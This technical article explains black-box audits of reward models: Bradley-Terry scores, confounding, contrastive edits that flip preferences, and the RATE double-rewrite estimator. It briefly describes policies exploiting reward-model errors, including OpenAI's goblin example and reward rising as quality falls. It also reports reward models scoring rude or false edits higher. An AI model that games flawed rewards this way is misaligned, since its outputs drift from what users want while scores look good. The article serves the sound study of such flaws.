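# Auditing reward models with counterfactual rewrites and exhaustive token search

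## What a reward model score says and what an audit can measure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train a reward model on those judgements. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

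A reward model's score doesn't include a reason. If one response gets 2.1 and another gets 0.4, the difference might come from accuracy, tone or a bulleted list, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. A black-box audit looks for the reason using only the reward model's inputs and outputs, not its weights, gradients or activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network). The auditor gives the model carefully chosen responses and sees how the score changes, but the hard part is working out why it changed.

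### From pairs of responses to a number

The training data consist of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one; nobody writes down that a response is worth 1.7. So developers need a formula that connects a score for each response to a choice between two of them, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength $p$, and A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If we write each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ can be any number, and then divide top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$, we get

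$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(A)-r(B)), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. If A scores one point more than B, A's strength is $e \approx 2.72$ times B's, and the formula predicts that people prefer A with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. With a two-point gap, the ratio is 7.39 to 1 and the probability is about 88%. Equal scores give 50% and a four-point gap gives about 98%, so each extra point raises the probability by less than the one before.

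To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model, called the base model, and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into one score. For each pair of chosen and rejected responses in the data, they compute the loss $-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))$ and adjust the weights to reduce it. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below. This procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

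That loss has no term for accuracy or politeness, so the reward model can learn to score text by any feature that helps predict the annotators' choices, including features they never meant to reward. When this gives the model a consistent preference that people would not endorse, the model has a bias.

### Why only differences count

Adding 10 to a reward model's score for every response to one particular prompt leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged, because they depend only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. More generally, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ gives a reward model that fits the preference data equally well, so the data do not determine these constants.

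If two responses to a cooking question score 3 and 1, and two responses to a legal question score −5 and −7, the reward model predicts an 88% chance in each pair that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The scores don't show that the cooking answers are better than the legal ones. An auditor can remove $C(x)$ by subtracting one score from another for the same prompt, but averaging raw scores over many prompts may leave it in.

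Raw scores are even less comparable across reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gave ten open-source reward models the same prompt, which asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and scored a large set of one-token responses. The average score was about −30.4 for one reward model and 16.6 for another. Two reward models from the same developer, built on the same base model, averaged −30.4 and −9.3. The spread of scores also varied widely. One reward model had an average of 0.03 and a variance below 0.001, so a one-point gap would be more than thirty standard deviations for that model, but less than a third of a standard deviation for the model that averaged −30.4.

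An auditor can get around this by reporting an effect in standard deviations of each reward model's own scores instead of in points. *DARC* (2026) describes a similar step in a method for choosing among a language model's candidate responses. An optional variant of the method uses several reward models, and it makes their scores comparable by subtracting each model's average score for the candidates and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores.

 

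An auditor can do much the same with an effect, reporting it in standard deviations of that model's own scores instead of in points.

Even within one prompt and one reward model, the size of a gap is uncertain, because the 73% is a prediction and may be wrong. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reward models' probabilities match how often people prefer one response to the other, and found that this calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy. A reward model can pick the right winner and still be over-confident about it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that this is tolerable for improving a policy, since the reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That seems fair, but it means an auditor can trust the direction of an effect more than its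 size.

### Why errors matter

Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Lambert describes a typical pattern in which the reward keeps rising during training while the quality of the responses peaks and then declines. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI had designed one reward signal to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, that signal tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task. The models began to use goblins often in their metaphors, and this spread to responses written without the Nerdy prompt.

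### Polite, or just long?

Suppose you want to know whether a reward model gives higher scores for politeness, which is an attribute, or describable property, of a response. You could collect some responses, label each one as polite or plain, and compare the average scores. Here are eight invented responses to a single prompt, scored by an invented reward model that rewards only length, at 0.01 points per word.

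| Response | Tone | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polite | 240 | 2.4 |
| 2 | polite | 220 | 2.2 |
| 3 | polite | 200 | 2.0 |
| 4 | polite | 100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | plain | 200 | 2.0 |
| 6 | plain | 100 | 1.0 |
| 7 | plain | 40 | 0.4 |
| 8 | plain | 20 | 0.2 |

The reward model rewards length and has no preference about politeness. The polite responses happen to be longer, so they average 1.9 and the plain ones 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that one-point gap would be a 73% preference for politeness.

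This is confounding, which happens when something other than the attribute under test affects the score and also tends to occur with the attribute in the data. More data won't help, because eight million responses in the same proportions would still show a one-point gap, with a very small margin of error. The true effect is zero, so the one-point gap is the auditor's estimation error. This error is separate from the reward model's own bias, which in this case is towards length.

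The problem disappears if you compare responses of the same length. Responses 3 and 5 both have 200 words and score 2.0; responses 4 and 6 both have 100 words and score 1.0. But this only works because we knew to match on length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example, in which very negative film reviews also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. An auditor who hadn't thought of typos would attribute their effect on the score to sentiment.

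Reber and colleagues also showed the failure on a real model. They treated the output of a classifier that rates how positive a text is as a reward, and measured how much it depended on the length of a film review, which should matter little. They then selected sets of 9,374 reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The difference in average reward between long and short reviews shifted strongly with the selection, even though the classifier stayed the same. On several leading reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their rewriting method did, and smaller effects for sentiment.

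OpenAI's goblin check avoids only part of this problem by comparing outputs for the same task. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The 76.2% figure therefore doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it. This may not have mattered much for the repair, because OpenAI both removed the problematic reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

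### Changing one thing

Ideally, we would compare a counterfactual pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt that differ in only one attribute. If we make response 7 polite but keep its content and its length of 40 words, the invented reward model gives both versions 0.4. If we do this for all eight responses and subtract the plain version's score from the polite version's each time, the average difference is zero, which is the right answer.

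That average is the average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of medical trials. Reber and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $X$ the prompt, $Y(1)$ the response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the same response without it. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the prompts and responses in question. The simple comparison looks similar but isn't: it takes the responses that happen to be polite and the responses that happen to be plain, and those are different responses.

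The measured effect can depend on which responses you start from. Suppose the invented reward model also adds 0.6 points for politeness, but only in responses of 100 words or fewer. Four of the eight responses are that short, so the average treatment effect is 0.3. The average is 0.15 among the originally polite responses, where only one is short, and 0.45 among the plain ones, where three are. All three numbers are correct, but they describe different sets of responses. Reber and colleagues find that such figures can differ substantially on real reward models too, so a claim like "this reward model gives 0.3 points for politeness" needs a description of the responses used to measure it.

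A bigger difficulty is that the dataset contains only half of each pair. It has response 7 as somebody wrote it, but no polite version. Auditors therefore produce the missing version with a rewriter, a language model instructed to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Rewriters don't always do this exactly. If ours makes response 7 polite by adding a greeting and a friendly sign-off, 30 words in all, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the increase again seems to come from politeness when it really comes from length. The added length is an off-target change, and much of the work in this field involves detecting such changes or cancelling them out, for instance by rewriting each response twice.

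One might object that courtesy takes words, and that a greeting is simply part of being polite.

Neither the formula nor the scores can resolve this ambiguity. Reber and colleagues accept that some such ambiguity is unavoidable, and point out that the wording of the instruction determines what the auditor measures. "Be more polite" and "be more polite without adding words" define two different attributes, and a reward model may respond to one and not the other.

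### Three questions an audit can ask

An auditor may want to know what would reverse a particular preference. Suppose the reward model prefers response 3 (polite, 200 words) to response 6 (plain, 100 words). Removing the politeness from response 3 doesn't change the preference, but cutting it to 90 words causes a preference flip, so response 6 now scores higher. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) base their audit on edits like these in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. The approach suits reward models well because their scores have a clear meaning only when used to compare two responses.

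The average treatment effect is a separate result that measures how much an attribute matters on average. Neither result can replace the other. An attribute worth half a point on average will flip many close comparisons but none where the gap is three points. An average of zero could come from a reward model that ignores the attribute, or from one that adds half a point for it on medical questions and subtracts half a point on jokes.

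Both of these audits need somebody to name the attribute first, so they would miss a preference for goblins that nobody suspected. The remaining option is to look at which inputs score highest and lowest. For the invented reward model, the top input would be the longest text submitted, whatever it contained. An auditor who saw pages of filler at the top of the ranking could guess that the model rewards length, without first having a theory about politeness. Real responses are far too numerous to rank in full, but Christian and colleagues made the search exhaustive by limiting it to responses one token long. A ranking doesn't show why an input scored as it did. A word near the top might be there for its meaning or merely because it is common, and finding out which takes a further test.

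## Explaining one preference by editing the two responses

To find out why a reward model prefers response A to response B, Jiang and colleagues edit both responses. They make A worse in one respect, or B better, and check whether the preference flips. They call the results contrastive explanations because the edits explain why the model preferred A to B rather than why A got its score.

For a prompt $x$, the reward model prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ when $r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)$. An edit to one of the responses is counterfactual if it flips this preference, meaning that the edited $y^+$ scores below $y^-$ or the edited $y^-$ scores above $y^+$. An edit that leaves the preference unchanged is semifactual. A counterfactual edit supports a sentence like "if this reply had been less polite, the model would have preferred the other one", and a semifactual edit supports "even if this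 reply had been less polite, the model would still have preferred it". Jiang and colleagues treat an attribute as strongly relevant to a preference if editing it causes a flip, and as weakly relevant if it doesn't.

### Thirty edits per comparison

GPT-4o rewrites the responses using a fixed list of 15 attributes, including harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, relevance, informativeness, assertiveness, appropriateness, sensitivity, neutrality and "avoid-to-answer" (whether the response sidesteps the question). For each attribute, a two-step prompt has GPT-4o first find the words in the response that bear on the attribute, then change them. The change makes the response worse on that attribute if the reward model preferred it, or better if the reward model rejected it. Finding the words first should keep the edit from spreading to the rest of the text. With 15 attributes and two responses,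 each comparison yields 30 edited responses for the reward model to score.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on 150 test comparisons from each of three datasets. Two are halves of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences that Anthropic released. In the "helpful" half, people picked the more useful reply. In the "harmless" half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, and the dataset labels the other reply as preferred. The third dataset is HelpSteer2, from Nvidia. The three reward models are small by current standards, and all come from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Two, v1 and v2, use the DeBERTa architecture and differ in their training data. The third is built on Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter base model.

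Two baselines each made 15 attempts per response. The first was Polyjuice, an older tool that uses a fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce variations on a text. The second used GPT-4o again, but asked it for random changes without giving it a list of attributes. The table shows the share of comparisons in which at least one of the 15 edits flipped the preference, averaged over five random seeds.

| Dataset | Edits | Preferred response | Rejected response | Both |
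|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | by attribute | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Harmless | Polyjuice | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Harmless | random GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Helpful | by attribute | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Helpful | Polyjuice | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Helpful | random GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| HelpSteer2 | by attribute | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| HelpSteer2 | random GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

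The last column gives the main result, which is 0.69, 0.80 and 0.33 for the attribute edits and at most 0.26 for any baseline. The two columns before it are more informative. The baselines are about as good as the attribute edits at lowering the preferred response's score, and Polyjuice is better at it on the helpful data, as expected given that almost any damage to a good answer will lower its score. The baselines fail at improving the rejected response, but they weren't instructed to improve it. The comparison therefore shows that telling GPT-4o whether to make a response better or worse works, but not how much of the gain comes from the list of attributes. A closer baseline would ask GPT-4o to improve the rejected response without giving it any attributes.

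Only one of the 15 edits has to flip the preference, so a figure of 0.85 doesn't mean that a typical edit does. If the edits were independent, each would need only a 12% chance of flipping the preference for at least one to succeed 85% of the time. This doesn't bias the comparison with the baselines, which had as many attempts.

On HelpSteer2 the method found flips on both sides for only a third of the comparisons, and that figure varied a good deal between seeds (standard deviation 0.144). The edits also changed the meaning of responses less than on the other datasets. Jiang and colleagues measured this change as the cosine distance between numerical representations of the original and edited responses, which is zero when the representations point the same way. The average was 0.07 on HelpSteer2, 0.28 on the helpful data and 0.36 on the harmless data. Smaller edits probably explain some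 of the missing flips. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find a flip for any given comparison, and the comparisons without one are likely to be those where the reward model's preference was strongest.

### From single flips to a profile of the model

One explanation concerns one comparison. To describe a reward model more generally, Jiang and colleagues count flips over many comparisons. The preference flip rate of an attribute $a$ is the share of comparisons in which the edit for that attribute reverses the preference. For edits to the preferred response it is

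$$\mathrm{PFR}^+(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_i^{+,a}) < r(x_i, y_i^-)\,\big],$$

where $y_i^{+,a}$ is the preferred response after the edit and the bracket counts 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. Edits to the rejected response get a separate rate, because spoiling one text and improving another are different operations.

For this part, Jiang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons from each dataset and kept those on which the three reward models agreed. All three models then scored the same edited responses, so differences in the rewriting can't explain why their flip rates differ. Ranking the 15 attributes by flip rate gives each model a profile, and Kendall's $\tau$ measures how similar two profiles are. It is the share of attribute pairs that the two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it ranges from 1 for identical rankings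 to −1 for reversed ones.

On the helpful data and HelpSteer2, every correlation was between 0.47 and 0.79. On the harmless data, for edits to the preferred response, v1 and Pythia correlated at 0.68, but v2 correlated at only 0.16 with v1 and 0.10 with Pythia. The correlation between two random rankings of 15 items typically differs from zero by about 0.19, so v2's ranking was essentially unrelated to the others. The most influential attributes for v2 were harmlessness, avoid-to-answer, sensitivity and neutrality. When GPT-4o made a preferred response more harmful, v2 often ranked it below the response v2 had originally rejected.

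Jiang and colleagues take this to validate the method, because v2 was trained on the harmless data and, they write, the other two were not. The model cards partly support this. The card for v2, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists Anthropic's HH-RLHF among the training data and gives an accuracy of 69.25% on it, against 55.62% for v1, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAssistant's separate card for v1 lists no Anthropic data.

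Pythia is a less certain case. The training settings that a user posted on GitHub for a closely related 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model include a tenth of Anthropic's preference data. The model card for OpenAssistant's larger *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists the same share. Neither is the exact model that Jiang and colleagues audited, but if that model was trained the same way, both it and v2 were trained on some of this data, in different amounts.

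The contrast also appears for only one of the two responses. For edits to the rejected response on the same harmless data, v2 correlated 0.73 with Pythia and 0.54 with v1, so v2 was no longer the odd one out. The validation is still some evidence for the audit, since finding nothing unusual about v2 on this data would have been worrying, but it rests on one model. A stronger test would use reward models that differ only in their training data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes a suitable collection of 54 small models from two families, some trained with one of the two objectives and some with both, with three random seeds. Comparing the seeds would show how much a profile changes by chance.

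### Dog fights and a phone number

Jiang and colleagues also looked for single comparisons that illustrate a model's profile. Within each comparison, they ranked the attributes by how far editing each one moved the scores towards a reversal, and picked the comparison whose ranking best matched the overall ranking. For v2 on the harmless data, one such comparison concerned betting on dog fights, and the preferred reply avoided answering.

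Most of the edits had sensible effects. The preferred reply's score fell sharply when GPT-4o made it discuss dog fights more or turn to something irrelevant, and edits to that reply for avoid-to-answer, relevance and harmlessness each caused a flip. The rejected reply's score rose when GPT-4o added arguments against the betting, and five edits to that reply caused flips.

Other effects were less reassuring. The preferred reply scored higher when GPT-4o added false information or disrespectful language towards the user. The rejected reply scored higher with detailed advice on how to spot a winning dog, and in one case it overtook the preferred reply. Jiang and colleagues also tested two reward models with 8 billion parameters and found similar faults, notably higher scores for disrespectful edits. So the problem isn't limited to small, old models, but we can't tell from a few worked examples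 how common it is.

These results also don't show what the models were rewarding. A ruder reply to someone who wants to bet on dog fights may also condemn the betting more firmly, and a model trained on harmlessness data might well reward the condemnation despite the rudeness. To separate the two, you would need rude edits that don't change how strongly the reply condemns the betting, or rude edits to replies where there is nothing to condemn.

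In the other example, v1 and v2 both prefer a reply that declines to give out private information about a phone number over one that tries to find out who owns it. For v1, the five edits that most lowered the preferred reply's score concerned appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness and informativeness, and all five flipped the preference. For v2, the top five concerned sensitivity, informativeness, helpfulness, harmlessness and relevance, and only the first two flipped it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1's preference depends on the reply's manner and helpfulness, whereas v2's is based on the privacy problem, which is more trustworthy.

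That conclusion may be right, but the flips are weak evidence for it. Edits to sensitivity and informativeness caused flips in both models. The models differ only on attributes where v1 flipped and v2 didn't, possibly just because v2 started with a larger gap between its scores for the two replies.

### What a flip depends on

Let $g = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ be the gap between the original scores, and let $d$ be the amount by which an edit lowers the score of the preferred response. The edit flips the preference when $d > g$. In both comparisons below, which use invented scores, adding an insult to the preferred response lowers its score by 0.8 points.

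| Prompt | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Preferred after the insult | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | yes |
| How to file a tax return | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | no |

The insult has the same effect on both responses, but under the labels above, politeness is strongly relevant to the preference about bread and weakly relevant to the one about tax. The labels correctly describe what it would take to change each preference, but they misstate how much politeness affects the reward model's scores.

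The flip rate has the same problem. If seven of ten comparisons in one dataset have gaps below 0.8, and only two of ten do in another, the flip rates for insults are 70% and 20%, although the reward model penalises insults equally in both. This makes one published finding hard to interpret. For edits to rejected responses on HelpSteer2, Pythia was much more sensitive than the other two models on every attribute. Pythia may react more strongly to every kind of edit, or it may have given the original pairs closer scores, relative to the size of its reactions.

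Flip rates do have the advantage of not depending on the arbitrary units that make raw scores hard to compare across models. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles both $d$ and $g$, and adding a constant for each prompt changes neither.

The ranking of attributes within one model is reliable if each attribute has a constant effect. Otherwise, it may depend on the size of the gaps, even though every attribute faces the same ones. Suppose one edit always lowers the score by 0.5 points, and another lowers it by 3 points on a fifth of responses and has no effect on the rest, so their average effects are 0.5 and 0.6 points. If every gap is 1 point, the first edit never causes a flip and the second causes one 20% of the time. If every gap is 0.4 points, the first always causes a flip and the second still does so only 20% of the time. The ranking reverses even though each edit has the same effect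 on the scores in both cases.

An edit that raises the score of the preferred response can't cause a flip, so it counts as semifactual, and its attribute counts as weakly relevant. The disrespectful edits about dog fights fall into this category, so perhaps the most worrying behaviour in the study contributes nothing to the flip rate. Jiang and colleagues found it by looking at the scores themselves. They list as a limitation that the semifactual category mixes edits that moved the score part of the way towards a flip with edits that moved it in the opposite direction. Reporting each edit's change in score alongside whether it caused a flip would fix this, and the audit already collects the scores.

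### Did the edit change only its attribute?

Even a flip in a well-chosen comparison shows only that one text scored below another. The attribute's name comes from the instruction to GPT-4o, and GPT-4o may have changed other things too. In the dog-fight example, the edits for avoid-to-answer and sensitivity produced advice on spotting winning dogs, and few people would call betting tips a change in sensitivity.

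Jiang and colleagues also measured the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. The averages were 0.65 on the harmless data, 0.61 on the helpful data and 0.31 on HelpSteer2. These look like fractions of the response's length, in which case a typical edit on the first two datasets changed more than half the words. On the helpful data, that was more than either baseline changed. The edited responses stayed closer in meaning to the originals than the baselines' did on all three datasets, but a reward model can also react to wording, length and layout.

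Some edits seem to have improved the response overall, not only in the attribute they targeted. For rejected responses in the helpful data, only 75% of comparisons had at least one semifactual edit. In the other 25%, all 15 edits flipped the preference, whichever attribute GPT-4o was targeting, so these edits don't help much in identifying which attributes mattered. The two responses may have had nearly equal scores to begin with, so that any improvement was enough, or GPT-4o may have improved the whole response each time.

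Rewriting by GPT-4o can't alone explain all the preference flips, because its random changes flipped the preference in only 23% of the same cases, even with 15 attempts. But GPT-4o wasn't asked to improve the reply when making those random changes, so they don't show whether "make this more neutral" raised the score by making the reply more neutral or by making it better in general.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested attributes from contrastive explanations in *RewardExplainer*. Scores moved as predicted in both directions only 19% to 23% of the time, compared with 38% to 48% for explanations from a model they had trained for the purpose. GPT-4o picked three attributes for each pair in that test, so some of the failures may come from its choices rather than from the list of attributes.

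Jiang and colleagues compare each edited response directly with unedited text, so their estimate of an attribute's effect includes the effect of anything else GPT-4o changed. Reber and colleagues, however, rewrite each response a second time so that both texts being compared contain the changes the rewriter typically makes.

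## Rewriting twice to cancel the rewriter's own changes

Suppose a language model rewrites a sloppy, negative film review as a positive one and also corrects the spelling. To cancel this off-target change, Reber and colleagues use a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), which has the model make the new review negative again. This second rewrite has the original sentiment but keeps the corrected spelling. The auditor then compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both have good spelling, so the difference in score should come from sentiment.

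The audit starts with a set of prompts and responses and a label for each response, 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For an attribute like length, the auditor has to pick a cut-off. GPT-4o rewrites each response to have the opposite label, then rewrites the result to restore the original label. The reward model scores the texts. The instructions specify the change and tell GPT-4o to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues refined them through some trial and error. Some responses in the data were questions, and GPT-4o often answered them instead of rewriting them, so they added a sentence telling it not to.

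Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, or a quarter of a cent per review. An auditor can use the same rewrites to test any number of reward models, because the rewrites are made without using the reward model.

### One rewrite or two

Let $y$ be a response to the prompt $x$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be the text that comes back when the auditor asks the rewriter to give $y$ the label $w$. The ideal version, $y(w)$, has that label and matches $y$ in every other way. The rewrite error is the difference between the scores of the two:

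$$\epsilon_w = R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,w)) - R(x,y(w)).$$

If GPT-4o changes the sentiment perfectly but also fixes spelling in a way that raises the reward by half a point, the rewrite error is 0.5. Nobody can calculate this error for a real response, because that would require the ideal version, which the rewriter is only approximating.

Averaging over many responses doesn't remove the error either, because a rewriter tends to make the same kinds of unintended changes each time. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only for grammar edits.

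The table shows how to estimate the attribute's effect on a single response with one rewrite and with two.

| Original response | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| has the attribute | $R(x,y)-R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1))-R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$ |
| lacks the attribute | $R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1))-R(x,y)$ | $R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1))-R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$ |

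Every formula subtracts the score of a version without the attribute from the score of a version with it. With two rewrites, the original response is only the rewriter's input, and its score doesn't appear in the formula.

In one of the paper's examples, a response that has the attribute and is full of typos scores −7.6. GPT-4o removes the attribute but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. When GPT-4o puts the attribute back, the score stays at −5.6. If we compare the original with the first rewrite, the attribute's effect seems to be −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, a heavy penalty. Comparing the two rewrites instead gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, so the two-point difference came from the typos.

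To get from single responses to a result for the dataset, Reber and colleagues take averages. The average over the $n_1$ responses that originally had the attribute is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), and the average over the $n_0$ responses that lacked it is the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU). If the attribute is helpfulness, the ATT is the number of points that helpful responses would lose by becoming unhelpful, and the ATU is the number that unhelpful responses would gain by becoming helpful. The overall effect weights the two by the number of responses:

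$$\mathrm{ATE} = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,\mathrm{ATT} + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\,\mathrm{ATU}.$$

The method also works for an LLM judge, which compares two responses instead of scoring them separately. The auditor gives the judge the first rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite, and records which one the judge prefers.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. They divide the properties of a response into the attribute $w$, properties $z$ that the rewriter never changes (such as topic or language), and properties $\xi$ that it may change (such as spelling and sentence structure).

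The method assumes that the rewriter's off-target changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. More exactly, after any rewrite, the properties $\xi$ are a random draw from the same distribution in either direction. A rewriter that always fixes typos satisfies this assumption.

The assumption about the reward model is that the score is a sum,

$$R = f(x,w,z) + g(x,\xi),$$

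so that good spelling, for example, is worth the same number of points in a positive review as in a negative one.

Now take a response that has the attribute, and call its original spelling and sentence structure $v$. The three texts then have these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| original | $f(x,1,z)+g(x,v)$ |
| rewrite | $f(x,0,z)+g(x,\xi')$ |
| rewrite of the rewrite | $f(x,1,z)+g(x,\xi'')$ |

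Subtracting the score of the rewrite from the score of the rewrite of the rewrite gives

$$\big[f(x,1,z)-f(x,0,z)\big] + \big[g(x,\xi'')-g(x,\xi')\big].$$

Since $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, $g(x,\xi')$ and $g(x,\xi'')$ have the same average, so the second bracket averages to zero. That leaves $f(x,1,z)-f(x,0,z)$. This difference is the true effect, because the two texts in an ideal counterfactual pair share the same $v$, so $g(x,v)$ cancels when we subtract their scores.

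With one rewrite, the second bracket is instead $g(x,v)-g(x,\xi')$. It compares the original author's spelling with GPT-4o's, and there's no reason to expect that difference to average zero.

The same argument covers responses that lack the attribute, so the estimates of the ATT, the ATU and the overall effect are all correct on average. If the rewards are bounded and the responses are a random sample containing both labels, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and use the proof to show that imperfect rewrites can give the right answer in at least some circumstances.

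It helps to see what happens to each method when an assumption fails. Keep the sum, but let the rewriter's changes depend on direction. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the average number of points that the changeable properties contribute in original responses with and without the attribute. Let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the average number they contribute after a rewrite that adds the attribute and after one that removes it. If the dataset has equally many responses of each kind, and nothing else confounds the comparison, the estimation errors are:

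| Method | Estimation error |
|---|---|
| comparing averages, no rewriting | $u_1-u_0$ |
| one rewrite | $\tfrac12(u_1-u_0)+\tfrac12(e_1-e_0)$ |
| two rewrites | $e_1-e_0$ |

Rewriting twice completely removes the error from confounding in the dataset, but adds an error equal to the full difference between the rewriter's two directions. Rewriting once leaves half of each error.

### A rewriter that adds headings

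Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives 0.3 points for headings, and a rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens a response and removes them whenever it shortens one. None of the original responses has headings, so they all score 0.

Rewriting a short response to be long also adds headings, and the score rises to 0.3. Rewriting it to be short again returns the score to 0, so the difference between the long and short versions is 0.3. A long response scores 0 after the first rewrite shortens it and 0.3 after the second makes it long again, with headings, so the difference is also 0.3. Every response in the dataset produces the same error, so the audit reports an incorrect length effect of 0.3 with high confidence, and a larger dataset would only increase that confidence.

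The table compares this case with two others. The true effect is zero in all three, and half of the responses have the attribute.

| Case | Comparing averages | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos cost 2 points, and only responses with the attribute have them; the rewriter fixes them all | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| The rewriter's polish adds 0.5 points in either direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
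| Lengthening adds headings worth 0.3 points, shortening strips them | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

In the polish case, the single rewrite gets the right total by luck. It gives −0.5 for responses that have the attribute and +0.5 for those that lack it, and the two cancel because the groups are the same size. With headings, two rewrites do worse than one, and both do worse than no rewriting.

Comparing the scores of the twice-rewritten responses with those of the originals is a partial check for off-target changes. If the rewriter changed only the attribute, the two sets of scores would have the same distribution. Reber and colleagues ran this check on HH-RLHF responses, changing their sentiment and scoring them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and the distribution shifted. But the check can miss the changes that matter most to RATE. In the headings example, every short response still scores 0 after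 two rewrites, and only the long ones score higher than they did originally, so it would be worth running the check on the two groups separately.

He and colleagues tested how well a real rewriter adds and removes behaviours. They had GPT-5-mini do both, using 50 pairs of responses, and two language models graded from 1 to 10 how well each edit hit its target and preserved everything else. With a plain instruction, additions averaged 9.38 and removals 7.97 according to one grader, and 9.44 and 8.43 according to the other, so the rewriter was worse at removing behaviours than at adding them. The grades don't measure whether this changed any rewards, but it's the kind of asymmetry that the proof rules out.

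The gap narrowed when He and colleagues discarded behaviours that didn't distinguish the two responses and pointed the rewriter to the relevant passage first. Removals then averaged 9.32 and 9.19. An auditor could presumably do the same before each of RATE's rewrites.

He and colleagues guard against the rewriter's own changes differently, rewriting each response only once. They add a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and their strictest test requires the score to rise in the first case and fall in the second. General polish pushes both scores up, so it can't produce both results alone, but headings could if the rewriter adds and removes them along with the behaviour.

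Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, give more evidence that language models make unrequested changes when they rewrite text. They sent models 2,048 rewriting requests and used fixed formulas to measure each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length before and after. Their measure of side effects is 0 if a text moved only in the requested direction and 1 if none of the movement was in that direction. The median for the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.718. They also tested the version of GPT-4o that Reber and colleagues used, and the GPT models showed similar trends.

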